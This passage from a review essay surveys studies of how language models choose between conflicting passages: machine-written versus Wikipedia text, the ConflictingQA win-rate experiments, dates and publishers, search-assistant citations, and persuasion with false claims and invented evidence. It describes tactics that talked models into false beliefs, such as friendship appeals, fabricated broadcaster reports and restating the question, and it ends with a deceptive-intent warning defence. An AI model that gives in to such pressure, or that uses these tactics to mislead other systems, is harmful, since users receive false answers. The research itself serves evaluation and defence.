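Comparing Longpre's passages with Xie's fresh ones also means comparing human writing with machine writing. This matters less within Xie's own experiment, because the swapped passages were also originally machine-written. The remaining difference there is that ChatGPT wrote the fresh passages to support the rival answer, while the swapped ones had originally supported something else.

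*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models a pair of passages for each question, one from Wikipedia and one that a model had written as background. Only one passage led to the right answer. The study kept the average lengths of the two types within 3% of each other and randomised their order.

The models strongly favoured the machine-written text. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered correctly 91.3% of the time when the machine-written passage was the right one and 17.7% when the Wikipedia passage was. GPT-3.5 favoured the machine-written text even when that text did not repeat what the model had stored. On questions where the stored answer differed from both passages, GPT-3.5 gave the machine-written answer 67.8% of the time, the Wikipedia answer 12.9%, and its stored answer less than 1%.

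The preference came partly from how closely the machine-written text matched the question and partly from its completeness. Search systems usually cut articles into blocks of about 100 words, which can start or stop in the middle of a thought. To imitate this, the researchers had models write longer texts, then cut them to the length of the Wikipedia passages, either at the end of a sentence or wherever the limit fell. They also selected cases in which all versions were about equally similar to the question.

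The paper reports a preference score from −1 to 1. Converted into percentages, the scores give the share of answers that followed the wrong, machine-written passage, leaving aside replies that matched neither passage:

| Machine-written passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 80% | 82% | 81% |
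| Cut at the end of a sentence | 74% | 63% | 79% | 64% |
| Cut anywhere | 74% | 61% | 78% | 64% |

A broken final sentence made almost no difference, while an unfinished thought made a large difference in three of the four columns. This is some of the better evidence that the coherence of the whole passage matters and that surface polish matters little. It isn't conclusive, because a text written to fit 100 words probably gets to the point faster than the opening of a longer one. The cut passages also still beat Wikipedia, so completeness explains only part of the preference.

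Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of authorship more fully in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite human passages without changing the content, then put true and false answers into both the human and the machine versions. When the models answered questions from pairs of these passages, they showed no general preference for their own writing. This is consistent with the earlier result if machine-written passages have an advantage because they are composed to answer the question. A paraphrased Wikipedia passage has the machine's style but was not composed for that purpose.

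Chen and colleagues also found that the models leaned towards the true passages even on questions they couldn't answer unaided, and interpret this as sensitivity to factual accuracy. But a model that doesn't know the answer must rely on some other clue. The false passages were made by replacing the true answer in text written around it, so the models may have detected the same kind of misfit as in the sentence about London.

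Whether a person or a model wrote a passage can also affect whether a search system selects it for the answering model to read. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), a search system strongly favoured human text after training on human passages, and machine text after training on machine-written versions of them. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that differences in length don't explain such preferences. These results concern which passages reach the answering model's context, not whether the model adopts them.

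### How little polish a model needs

The broadest recent comparison suggests that models don't need retrieved documents to be fluently worded. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, gave four models the same retrieved documents in fourteen versions, including paraphrases, lists of facts, summaries and extracts. They asked 2,391 questions and made sure that at least one original document contained the answer to each.

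One version came from a program that deletes about half the words and leaves incoherent text. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No documents | Original | Paraphrase by Llama 3.3 | Half the words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 40.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 47.5% | 73.9% | 74.8% | 76.5% |

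Three models lost two to four points, while Mistral Nemo, which handled long inputs badly, improved. Length also had little effect when the text preserved the answer. Qwen still got 80.8% right with a summary less than 2% as long as the original. Ross and colleagues found no preference for machine-written versions either, after accounting for how often each version preserved the answer.

These documents were real and mostly helpful, and the models often had no correct stored answer. Extracting an answer from mangled text is easier than replacing a firmly stored answer because of it. Still, the result makes it unlikely that models reject swapped passages because of rough wording, since text with half its words missing is far rougher than the sentence about London.

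Evidence from real web searches suggests something similar. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,490 pairs of a fact-checked claim and a retrieved text with artificial test sets, including the one by Xie and colleagues. Half of the real texts took no clear position or were insufficient to settle the claim, whereas the artificial ones always took a side. The real texts also hedged more and were less explicit. No single feature, such as length or predictability of wording, correlated strongly with how much the models used a text, and features of its source mattered more. Experiments with passages that differ sharply in coherence may therefore overstate how much coherence matters in ordinary use.

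### World knowledge and learned preferences

A passage that contradicts world knowledge can have every kind of coherence except a full fit with that knowledge, and how much this fit matters seems to depend on the task. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers asked models to turn structured data, some true and some counterfactual, into prose. An AI judge rated how faithfully the prose reflected the data, and the counterfactual items scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With a different judge, the gap was three to four times as large, which is still small. But models have little reason to object to data they are only asked to write up, and they might not have known the facts well, since these concerned Czech and Slovak matters.

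Plausibility matters much more when developers try to train a falsehood into a model. Slocum and colleagues tried this with 24 false facts, by further training on documents that treated them as true. The probability the model gave a false fact beforehand explained around 60% of the variation in how well the training worked, on most of their measures.

Models' preferences about style may also come from training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people, gave each of them two conflicting biographies in different styles, trained Llama 2 7B on both, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. It favoured newspaper style over the style of a novel 63.9% of the time, newspaper style over social media 60.7%, and correct spelling over bad spelling 59.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific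 reports.

Li and colleagues explain this preference by noting that newspapers agree with the rest of the training text more often than novels do, so a model can learn to treat newspaper style as a sign of reliable content. This would be reasonable under Bayes' rule, which counts polish as evidence only where it goes with truth. To test the explanation, they added texts in a neutral style that supported one version or the other. The preference disappeared when the newspaper and novel versions had equal support, and the model came to prefer the novels when nine out of ten of the added texts agreed with them.

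## Relevance to the question compared with style

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises research in which people decide whether to trust a web page by weighing its publisher, content and presentation, and fall back on rules of thumb when checking the source properly would take too much effort. A language model could rely on the same clues or on quite different ones.

Suppose the question is whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, causes cancer. A passage's relevance is how directly it addresses that question, so a page on aspartame and cancer is more relevant than a history of sweeteners. Its style is how it is written and presented, including its tone, its vocabulary and whether it has references. The quality of its reasons is how strongly its evidence supports its answer. A page can address the question directly and in sober scientific prose even if its only evidence is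 one patient's story.

### ConflictingQA and the win rate

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested relevance and style on real web pages. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions on 191 subjects, such as "Are electric cars really green?", and searched Google for pages on each side. From each page they took the 512-token passage that best matched the question, and kept it only if two models agreed on which side it supported. They called the collection ConflictingQA. The tested models were given each passage without its web address, date or headings.

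Those models were Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, Claude Instant and GPT-4. The researchers also dropped any paragraph that the tested model read differently from the two judges. For Llama 2, this left 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs averaging 365 words.

In each test, a model received a question with one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and had to give a one-word answer. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because models can favour whichever text comes first or last. They then scored each paragraph by its win rate:

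win rate = comparisons in which the model gives the paragraph's answer ÷ all comparisons with opposing paragraphs

Suppose a paragraph linking aspartame to cancer is paired with each of five paragraphs that deny the link. Showing each pair in both orders gives ten comparisons. If the model answers "yes" in seven of them, the paragraph's win rate is 70%.

A paragraph's win rate depends on the paragraphs it is compared with, so 70% against weak ones may mean less than 50% against strong ones. It also depends on the model's leaning. A model that tends to answer "yes" about aspartame will give every "yes" paragraph a high win rate, however bad it is. To correct for this, the researchers balanced the data so that each answer to a question had as many convincing paragraphs as unconvincing ones.

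### What made a paragraph win

The researchers first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. The strongest was similarity to the question, which they measured by having a separate model convert the question and the paragraph into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. This similarity correlated strongly with winning for every model except GPT-4. Sharing a run of words with the question also correlated with winning, but less strongly. With Llama 2, paragraphs won slightly more often if they had low perplexity, meaning that their wording was predictable to another language model. Readability, scored from the length of words and sentences, made no difference.

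GPT-4 may not be a real exception. After balancing, its sample had only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models, and a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small.

A page that closely matches the question may also contain better evidence, so the correlations don't show that relevance caused the wins. Wan and colleagues therefore edited the "yes" paragraphs, mostly by prompting Claude Instant, and measured the win rates again. For comparison, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the original paragraphs. Adding scientific references, adding information or rewriting in a more objective tone did no better than this, and sometimes worse. But adding an opening line that said the text was about the question, and then quoted the question, raised the win rate substantially.

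Of the relevance edits, adding that opening line best isolates relevance, because it leaves the rest of the paragraph unchanged. In another edit, Claude Instant added a sentence that made the paragraph's answer obvious, and in a third it emphasised the sentences that answered the question. Both of these edits also made the claim more explicit, which may be why they worked.

Some of the style edits are open to a similar objection. The instruction for "more information" asked for sentences unrelated to the question, so this edit diluted the paragraph and was a poor test of whether extra evidence would help. The objective rewrite could remove an argument along with its tone. In the paper's example, the original urges readers to verify strange requests by landline, while the rewrite only reports that landlines may be more secure and are in decline. Such a change could easily make a paragraph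 less convincing to models even if they had no bias against an objective tone.

The paper concludes that models largely ignore stylistic features that matter to people. The edits support this for references and an academic tone, which were added while keeping the content otherwise similar. They don't show that models ignore the quality of reasons, because no edit made a paragraph's evidence for its answer better or worse.

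### How far the result reaches

Favouring the more relevant passage is often sensible. For "Are coral snakes found in Africa?", ConflictingQA has one paragraph that lists Africa among the homes of Old World coral snakes and another that says the snakes live in the southern United States. The second counts as a "no" but doesn't really contradict the first, so a good reader would follow the first. The added opening line, however, shouldn't affect which passage a reader believes, because the author of a false page can write it as easily as the author of a true one, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.

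The researchers told the models to use only the supplied text. When two paragraphs disagreed, either answer followed that instruction, so the choice still showed a preference. But the researchers didn't record what the models would have answered without any paragraphs. A high win rate therefore shows that the models preferred a paragraph to the opposing ones, but not whether it changed a stored answer.

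The questions add to this uncertainty. People disagree more about whether electric cars are green than about who produced *The Cardinal*, and a model may have no firm answer to a disputed question. The prompts may also have influenced the results. Triedman and Shmatikov chose not to use ConflictingQA in their work because they thought the wording of its prompts could strongly bias the replies.

Wan and colleagues sorted the paragraphs by the side they took, without labelling them true or false. If models show the same preferences with false passages, someone writing a false page to compete with an accurate one would gain more from restating the question than from adding references. That possibility is worrying for contested subjects, but it is much less clear that restating the question would help a false page override something the model has learned well.

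### Ratings and choices

Wan and colleagues showed models one paragraph at a time and asked them to rate the source's credibility from one to five, giving examples based on human ratings. These ratings hardly predicted which paragraphs the models sided with when paragraphs conflicted.

The researchers take this to mean that models can't express in words how convincing they find a text. A simpler explanation for part of the mismatch is that the model rated the paragraph without seeing the question. If the model favors paragraphs that match the question, a rating made without the question can't predict which paragraph it will favor. Credibility also differs from convincingness. A reader can trust a medical website and still find that its page on sweeteners doesn't settle whether aspartame causes cancer.

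Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, made a closer comparison on newer models. In their invented scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact. One source was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the models, in separate requests, which source had the better record and which answer the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

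| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in answers after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

A reasoner with no other evidence should side with the source that has the better record, which would produce a shift of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol did this. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better source almost every time, but the exchange had no net effect on its answers. So, for this clue, the gap between recognising it and using it persists in some recent models but has closed in at least one.

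The gap also depends on the prompt. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the shift for Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the same facts into a ledger and adding a principle for weighing them raised it to 64.4 points. The model evidently already had the information but needed prompting to apply it.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found another such gap, this time with text that sounds analytical. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity. They varied how one dissenting source presented its estimate and measured how far the model moved towards it:

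pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (dissenter's estimate − average of the other sources)

The pull is the fraction of the distance from the others' average to the dissenter's estimate that the model moves. If the others average 82%, the dissenter says 49% and the model settles on 60%, the pull is 22 ÷ 33, or about 0.67. A bare claim had almost no pull, and neither did technical jargon from the wrong field. A plausible description of a method moved the models most of the way from the consensus towards the dissenter. This conflicts with a simple reading of ConflictingQA, in which signs of scholarship have no effect. The results may differ because a description of a suitable method is also a reason to trust an estimate, whereas a reference attached to unchanged text adds little.

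But the models didn't check whether the numbers made sense. In one scenario the dissenter reported a margin of error 50 to 60 times too narrow for the size of the study. All six models nearly always identified this flaw when they reviewed the claim alone. Among four sources, though, impossible statistics swayed Opus 4.5 almost as much as valid ones (0.67 compared with 0.68 across the three scenarios). For GPT-5.4 the figures were 0.48 and 0.58, so it may have discounted the impossible statistics a little.

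Pradhan and Goley report that telling models to verify the statistics made them more sceptical in general but did not enable them to pick out the bad numbers. Their figures for Opus 4.5, however, seem to show some of that ability, since the instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05. For Sonnet 4.5, the two fell by about the same amount.

### Arguments that persuade people

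*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) provides stronger evidence on how people and models differ, using arguments that people had already judged. The arguments came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. The study collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply under the same post. Eight models then played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

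The models agreed with the real posters only slightly more than they would by chance. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links, but replies that used words absent from the original post were more persuasive to people (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no effect) and less persuasive to models (0.91). This resembles the preference for relevance in ConflictingQA, though here the models preferred replies close to somebody's opinion rather than to a question.

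Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no clear effect on models. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, but there were only about 60 such replies. The researchers also say that models respond more to formatting, such as bullet points, than people do. That seems doubtful, because the estimated effects were nearly identical (1.05 for models and 1.06 for people) and the effect on people only just missed statistical significance.

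Playing a role may affect these judgements too. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight were harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted failed arguments in 37.6% of all judgements when playing the poster and in 8.6% as an observer.

Models were less swayed than people by one aspect of presentation, a label saying who wrote the text. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of news comments from one to five. Some comments contained fallacies, such as treating a practice as right because it is traditional. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label and 3.35 with the label "written by human". The same labels did not reliably change the ratings given by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

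The models ignored the label, but they were no better than people at telling sound reasoning from fallacious reasoning. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated sound comments only about 0.7 points higher than fallacious ones, and Gemini rated them about 1.2 points higher. The gap was about 1.4 points for people who saw no label. These are ratings of single comments, and a model that rates an argument as poor might still follow it when answering a question.

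### Dates, publishers and page appearance

ConflictingQA removed almost everything about a web page except its text. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, tested the effect of restoring that information. They gave models a yes-or-no question with two opposing web pages and swapped the pages' publication dates, stated sources or visual appearance. Because the text stayed the same, any systematic change in the answer must come from the swapped feature.

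Changing the pages' dates changed most models' answers, but changing the sources had little effect. The pages' appearance strongly affected Claude 3, which could view images of them. A newer date is a good reason to prefer a page when the question is about the current football champions, but a poor reason when it is about who produced a 1963 film. Newer dates and attractive designs are also easy to fake.

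A publication date is different from the time of the events described, since someone can write today about last year. Zhang and colleagues varied the time of the events separately from the order of the reports in the prompt. Changing the time shifted GPT-6 Sol's answers by 99.8 points, while changing the order shifted them by only 0.2, so a model can follow the chronology almost regardless of where a report appears. Qwen3.5-27B was sensitive to both, with shifts of 52.3 points for time and 43.7 for order.

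In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) found that publishers' names had a small effect on how models ranked products. They gave the small models behind ChatGPT's and Gemini's search services fixed product descriptions and third-party excerpts. Revealing who published the excerpts changed the rankings 1.3 times as much as repeating the prompt for ChatGPT's model, and 1.6 times as much for Gemini's. Revealing the products' brands had a larger effect, at 2.1 and 3.3 times respectively. Models may still treat some publishers differently. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses equally plausible claims to compare types of source, such as newspapers and social media, which may differ more than one commercial website does from another.

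### Search assistants

A search assistant chooses which pages to read, so relevance can matter before the model reads any of them. Chen and Koudas collected 143,249 answers about home internet services from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days in 2026 and recorded the pages the answers cited.

Pages with a section of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than other pages, and pages with a named author received 15% more. Both advantages disappeared when the researchers compared pages on the same website, because the websites that assistants frequently cite use these features more. The advantage of matching users' questions remained in the same comparison. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation more closely received 15.5% more citations. Wan and colleagues also compared text from different websites when they calculated their correlations,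 so the correlations could be distorted in the same way, although their edits avoid this problem.

Relevance seems to help a page mostly at the search stage. When the researchers replayed the questions, every page ChatGPT cited was one its own search had returned. It consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three, usually from near the top of the list. Once the researchers accounted for a page's rank, its match to the question and its other features added fairly little to their predictions of which pages ChatGPT would cite. Part of the advantage of a high rank came from position alone. ChatGPT's model cited the same source 60% of the time when it came first among eight and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such difference.

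This may help explain why advice on writing for search assistants is inconsistent. Triedman and Shmatikov cite earlier work in which adding statistics and quotations made a page much more prominent in model-written search answers. Chen and Koudas cite a newer benchmark in which most such methods were ineffective or harmful. Experiments that fix the set of pages in advance measure only what happens after the search.

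Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether a model has adopted a claim, because it can cite a page without accepting the page's claim and can answer without citing anything. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the user hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand.

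## False claims supported by arguments and invented evidence

The edits that made no difference in ConflictingQA mostly changed how a paragraph was presented, not its evidence. Argued persuasion, which does change the evidence, is an attempt to change a model's answer by giving reasons, evidence or appeals for a claim as well as stating it. Some models adopt a false claim even when it comes with no support, so the effect of argued persuasion is the adoption it produces beyond what the claim alone would produce.

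### Appeals to logic, credibility and emotion

*The Earth is Flat because* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested persuasion in conversation with three kinds of appeal that go back to Aristotle. A logical appeal offers facts and reasoning, a credibility appeal relies on the standing of the speaker or source, and an emotional appeal tries to arouse feelings such as sympathy or fear.

One question was who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The correct answer is Jonah, and the false claim was that it was Noah. The logical appeal was that the only whale large enough to swallow a man had died out before Jonah's time. In the credibility appeal, the speaker claimed to have spent a lifetime studying the Bible's original languages. The emotional appeal described how astonished ancient people must have been by the story. GPT-4 wrote all these messages and was allowed to make up facts, so a "logical"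 appeal here is mostly invented evidence arranged as an argument. The categories also overlap, since the supposed scholar in the credibility appeal also gave a reason, blaming the confusion on a quirk of language.

The researchers collected 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer and tested five models, each on the questions it got right. Every conversation began with the bare claim, followed by up to three messages using one kind of appeal. In a control condition, the user repeated the bare claim instead. After each turn, the researchers asked the question again as a multiple-choice item with a "don't know" option. They kept this check out of the conversation history so it couldn't affect later replies. They ended the conversation when the model chose a wrong answer.

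In 26% to 46% of conversations, depending on the set of questions, ChatGPT agreed with the user at least once but still chose the right answer in the hidden check. If only the replies had been scored, these conversations would have counted as adoption.

On Natural Questions, these are the shares of initially right answers that had become wrong by the fourth turn, when the false claim simply denied the right answer ("it was not Jonah"):

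| Model | Claim repeated | Emotional | Credibility | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.7% | 28.0% | 45.2% | 50.2% |
| ChatGPT | 64.4% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 66.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 56.9% | 54.3% | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.4% | 64.8% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 81.5% | 80.7% | 85.0% | 86.4% |

Across all the question sets, logical appeals had the highest rate in 15 of 20 comparisons and credibility appeals in the other five. The advantage of logical appeals over repeating the claim varied widely between models. They were more than three times as effective for GPT-4, but added only about two points for ChatGPT, because the bare claim had already produced nearly all of the effect. Emotional appeals did worse than plain repetition on three of the five models.

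GPT-4 was much harder to mislead when the false claim named a specific alternative, such as Noah, than when it only said "not Jonah". With a named alternative, repetition succeeded 3.6% of the time and logical appeals 16.4%. This is probably because the model can use what it knows about Noah to reject him, while "not Jonah" gives it less to contradict.

The appeals averaged more than 200 words, while the bare claim was one sentence, so GPT-4's results could partly reflect length and detail. The stopping rule also inflates every figure somewhat, because a model whose answer was unstable had four chances to give a wrong one. Neither problem explains why logical appeals were usually more effective than emotional ones.

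### Later conversations with newer models

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, repeated this design with six models, none of them among the leading models of 2026. The yes-or-no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. Subtracting the models' robustness scores from 100 gives the share of answers that the four kinds of message overturned, on average:

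| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0% | 57.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.3% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.1% | 71.2% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 95.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% |

Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was persuaded twice as often as the 7-billion-parameter one on hateful posts. The medical results are worrying, but they may reflect weak knowledge as much as persuasion. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but a smaller model could have been far less sure of the same answers.

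These conversations also began with the bare claim, and in the part of the study where models stated their confidence, 62% of all changes came at that first turn, before the user had given any argument. The figure was 82.5% for Llama 3.2 3B but only 19% for GPT-4o-mini, which made nearly half of its changes at the second turn, where most conversations had their first argument. Much as with ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023, the weaker models gave way to assertion, while the stronger ones mostly held out until the user offered a reason.

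Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the messages, once in a politer tone and once with statistics, which it was free to invent. The statistical versions persuaded less well than the originals in 11 of 18 combinations of model and topic, but the polite versions did worse than the originals in 13, so the rewriting itself probably weakened the messages. Comparing the two rewrites with each other is therefore fairer. On the medical questions, the statistical versions overturned more answers than the polite ones in all six models, though only by about two to six points.

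The effect of authority depended on the model. Attributing the message to a supervisor raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate on general knowledge from 54.7% to 68.4% but lowered Mistral's from 91.1% to 72.6%. Asking a model to state its confidence with each answer lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressured eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 to accept false claims, without offering any evidence. They chose claims that hardly anyone would expect a model to accept, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain or that 2 + 2 = 5, and adapted their approach to each reply. Some of the earlier models, including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, accepted the claim about Barcelona after the user had established that user and model were friends and that friends trust each other. The user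 got GPT-4o to concede that its convictions were statistical products of its training data, then argued that it couldn't be sure about the Moon landings. GPT-4o eventually called accepting the hoax claim "reasonable", but didn't assert that the landings were faked.

Some of the newer models held out longer and rejected tactics that had worked on the earlier ones, but for each of the five tested facts, there was at least one conversation in which a model gave in. The researchers were looking for any path that worked, so their results show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. They also counted openly suspending judgement as giving in, though this is a much milder failure than adopting a false claim, particularly when the user's argument is about whether the model can know anything.

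### Invented evidence about the news

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind ConflictingQA, uses false claims about news instead of trivia. GPT-4.1 wrote three false claims from each of 1,600 articles on eight subjects, 4,800 in total. The easy claims contain plain errors or exaggerations, the medium ones mix true and false details, and the hard ones stay close to the article but change its meaning through a subtle distortion or omission.

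GPT-4.1 also wrote three short pieces of supporting text for each claim and revised them over several rounds to make them more credible. One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and the internet across Latin America. One supporting text for it began as a remark from someone surprised to learn that eclipses could do this. After three rounds, it described a segment on Chile's national broadcaster in which local astronomers explained the danger.

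The researchers asked six models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are GPT-5's average scores, with the share of claims it rated 4 or 5 in brackets:

| Claims | No evidence | First drafts | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.19 (0.4%) | 1.26 (0.1%) | 2.86 (37.0%) |
| Medium | 1.70 (2.5%) | 1.61 (0.4%) | 3.65 (64.1%) |
| Hard | 1.94 (4.7%) | 1.72 (1.0%) | 3.91 (74.4%) |

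Adding supporting text was not enough by itself to raise the score. On the hard claims, the first drafts lowered GPT-5's score from 1.94 to 1.72, while the revised versions raised it to 3.91. A single round of revision was enough to reach 3.57. The effect therefore depended on the apparent quality of the evidence, all of which was invented.

Revision changed the texts in several ways at once. Their average length grew from 23 words to 51. The share that mentioned a date or time rose from 4% to 44%, and the share that named one of five well-known news organisations rose from under 1% to 26.5%. In the eclipse example, the revised text also states the claim outright, while the first draft only assumes it. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, but it does show that the number of texts mattered less, since one revised text produced most of the effect of three.

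### How large is a 93% rise?

The paper's headline result is that refined evidence raised belief in false claims by an average of 93%. This figure is hard to interpret because it averages percentage increases on a scale that starts at 1. For example, GPT-5's score on the hard claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91, an increase of 102%. If the researchers had numbered the same five options from 0 to 4, the same answers would have produced a rise from 0.94 to 2.91, an increase of 210%.

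Averaged over the models, scores rose by about 1.5 points on easy claims and 1.6 on hard ones, out of a possible 4. The percentage increases, 117% and 78%, make the easy claims look more affected, mainly because their scores started closer to 1. The share of claims rated 4 or 5 is a better guide, and on that measure GPT-5 did much worse on the hard claims.

It is less clear how much of this movement was a mistake. Under the standard of reasonable updating, a reader who can't check a report should give some weight to named experts on a national broadcaster, and much less to a stranger's surprised remark. GPT-5 did roughly that. The question also asked for a judgement based on the supplied evidence, so a high score partly reflects following instructions. Many of the claims distort details of particular news stories, and the researchers didn't establish that the models had stored answers that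 contradicted them.

The test included no true claims, so the low scores without evidence don't show whether a model can detect falsehoods. A model that distrusted every unsupported news item, true or false, would also have scored near 1.9.

GPT-5's errors on the easy claims are harder to excuse, because an ordinary reader was supposed to recognise these claims as wrong. After reading the revised evidence, GPT-5 rated 37% of them 4 or 5. In a smaller test with 250 real false claims, its average rating rose from 1.65 to 3.02, and the share it rated 4 or 5 rose from 4% to 43%. GPT-4.1 had correctly identified all 250 as false, so other models probably had some basis for rejecting them too.

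Wan, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the evidence changed the models' advice. They wrote 800 questions of the kind a worried reader might ask, using only claims on which the invented evidence had already misled GPT-5, and gave the model its own explanation of its score when it wrote the advice. GPT-5's suggestions changed in 29% of cases, often from caution to something riskier. In the other 71%, it gave much the same advice even though the evidence had misled it about the claim. Because the questions covered only these claims and the model was given its earlier explanation, the 29% doesn't apply to false claims in general.

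### Reasoning and model size

Many newer models can reason, meaning they work through a problem in writing before they answer. Wan, Wu and colleagues found that reasoning made one model, Qwen-turbo, more vulnerable to false claims. After three rounds of revision, its scores were 23.1% higher with reasoning than without. On the hard claims, it scored 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without.

The researchers suggest that reasoning models care more about whether the evidence is coherent than about whether it fits the facts. There is another way to read the same figures:

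| Qwen-turbo, hard claims | No evidence | First drafts | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

With reasoning, the model gave slightly less credit to the weak drafts and much more to the polished versions, so it distinguished more sharply between evidence that looked poor and evidence that looked good. This helps when most credible-looking evidence is genuine but is harmful when all of it is invented. This result comes from only one model. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model without reasoning, scored 4.07 on the same claims, so lacking reasoning does not protect a model from invented evidence.

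The paper's claim that larger models can be more susceptible is less well supported. Qwen 2.5 72B gave higher final scores than the 32-billion-parameter version, but it also started higher. On the hard claims, the evidence raised the larger model's score less than the smaller model's (1.29 points versus 1.79).

### A warning about deceptive intent

Even when evidence is hard to disprove, its intended effect on readers might reveal that it is deceptive. Wan, Wu and colleagues built a defence on this idea, called Deceptive Intent Shielding. A separate analyst model reads the claim and the evidence, explains how the evidence might influence readers, and adds a warning if the evidence seems to support the claim. The main model reads this note before it reads the evidence.

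The notes helped. On the hard claims with revised evidence, GPT-5's average fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with GPT-4.1 as the analyst, 3.37 with GPT-5, and 3.51 with Qwen 2.5 72B. The drop to 2.81 may overstate the benefit, since GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence.

There are good reasons to expect that the defence would also lower trust in true evidence. To show that intent is detectable, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the invented texts, and it judged that about 99% of them supported their claims directly or indirectly. But honest evidence also supports its claim, as when an accurate report of a drug trial is meant to make readers believe that the drug works. Supporting a claim is deceptive only if the writer knows that the claim is false or the evidence is fabricated, and the classification didn't test for either.

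All the evidence in the experiment was false, so an analyst that warned about everything would have got a perfect result. The human evaluation, in which two experts rated the warnings 4.22 out of 5 for usefulness, has the same limitation. Neither tested true claims with genuine evidence. If the warnings lowered scores for true claims as much as for false ones, they would be making the model more suspicious without helping it tell truth from falsehood. Pradhan and Goley reported this kind of general increase in scepticism when they told models to verify statistics.

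Some of the benefit may also come from ordinary fact-checking. In the paper's example, the false claim is that X-rays of a portrait revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie to have been a woman. The warning mentions the persuasive use of technology, but it also says that no credible historical scholarship supports the claim. This second point is useful but has little to do with intent. It requires knowledge of the subject, which the analyst is least likely to have for recent news.

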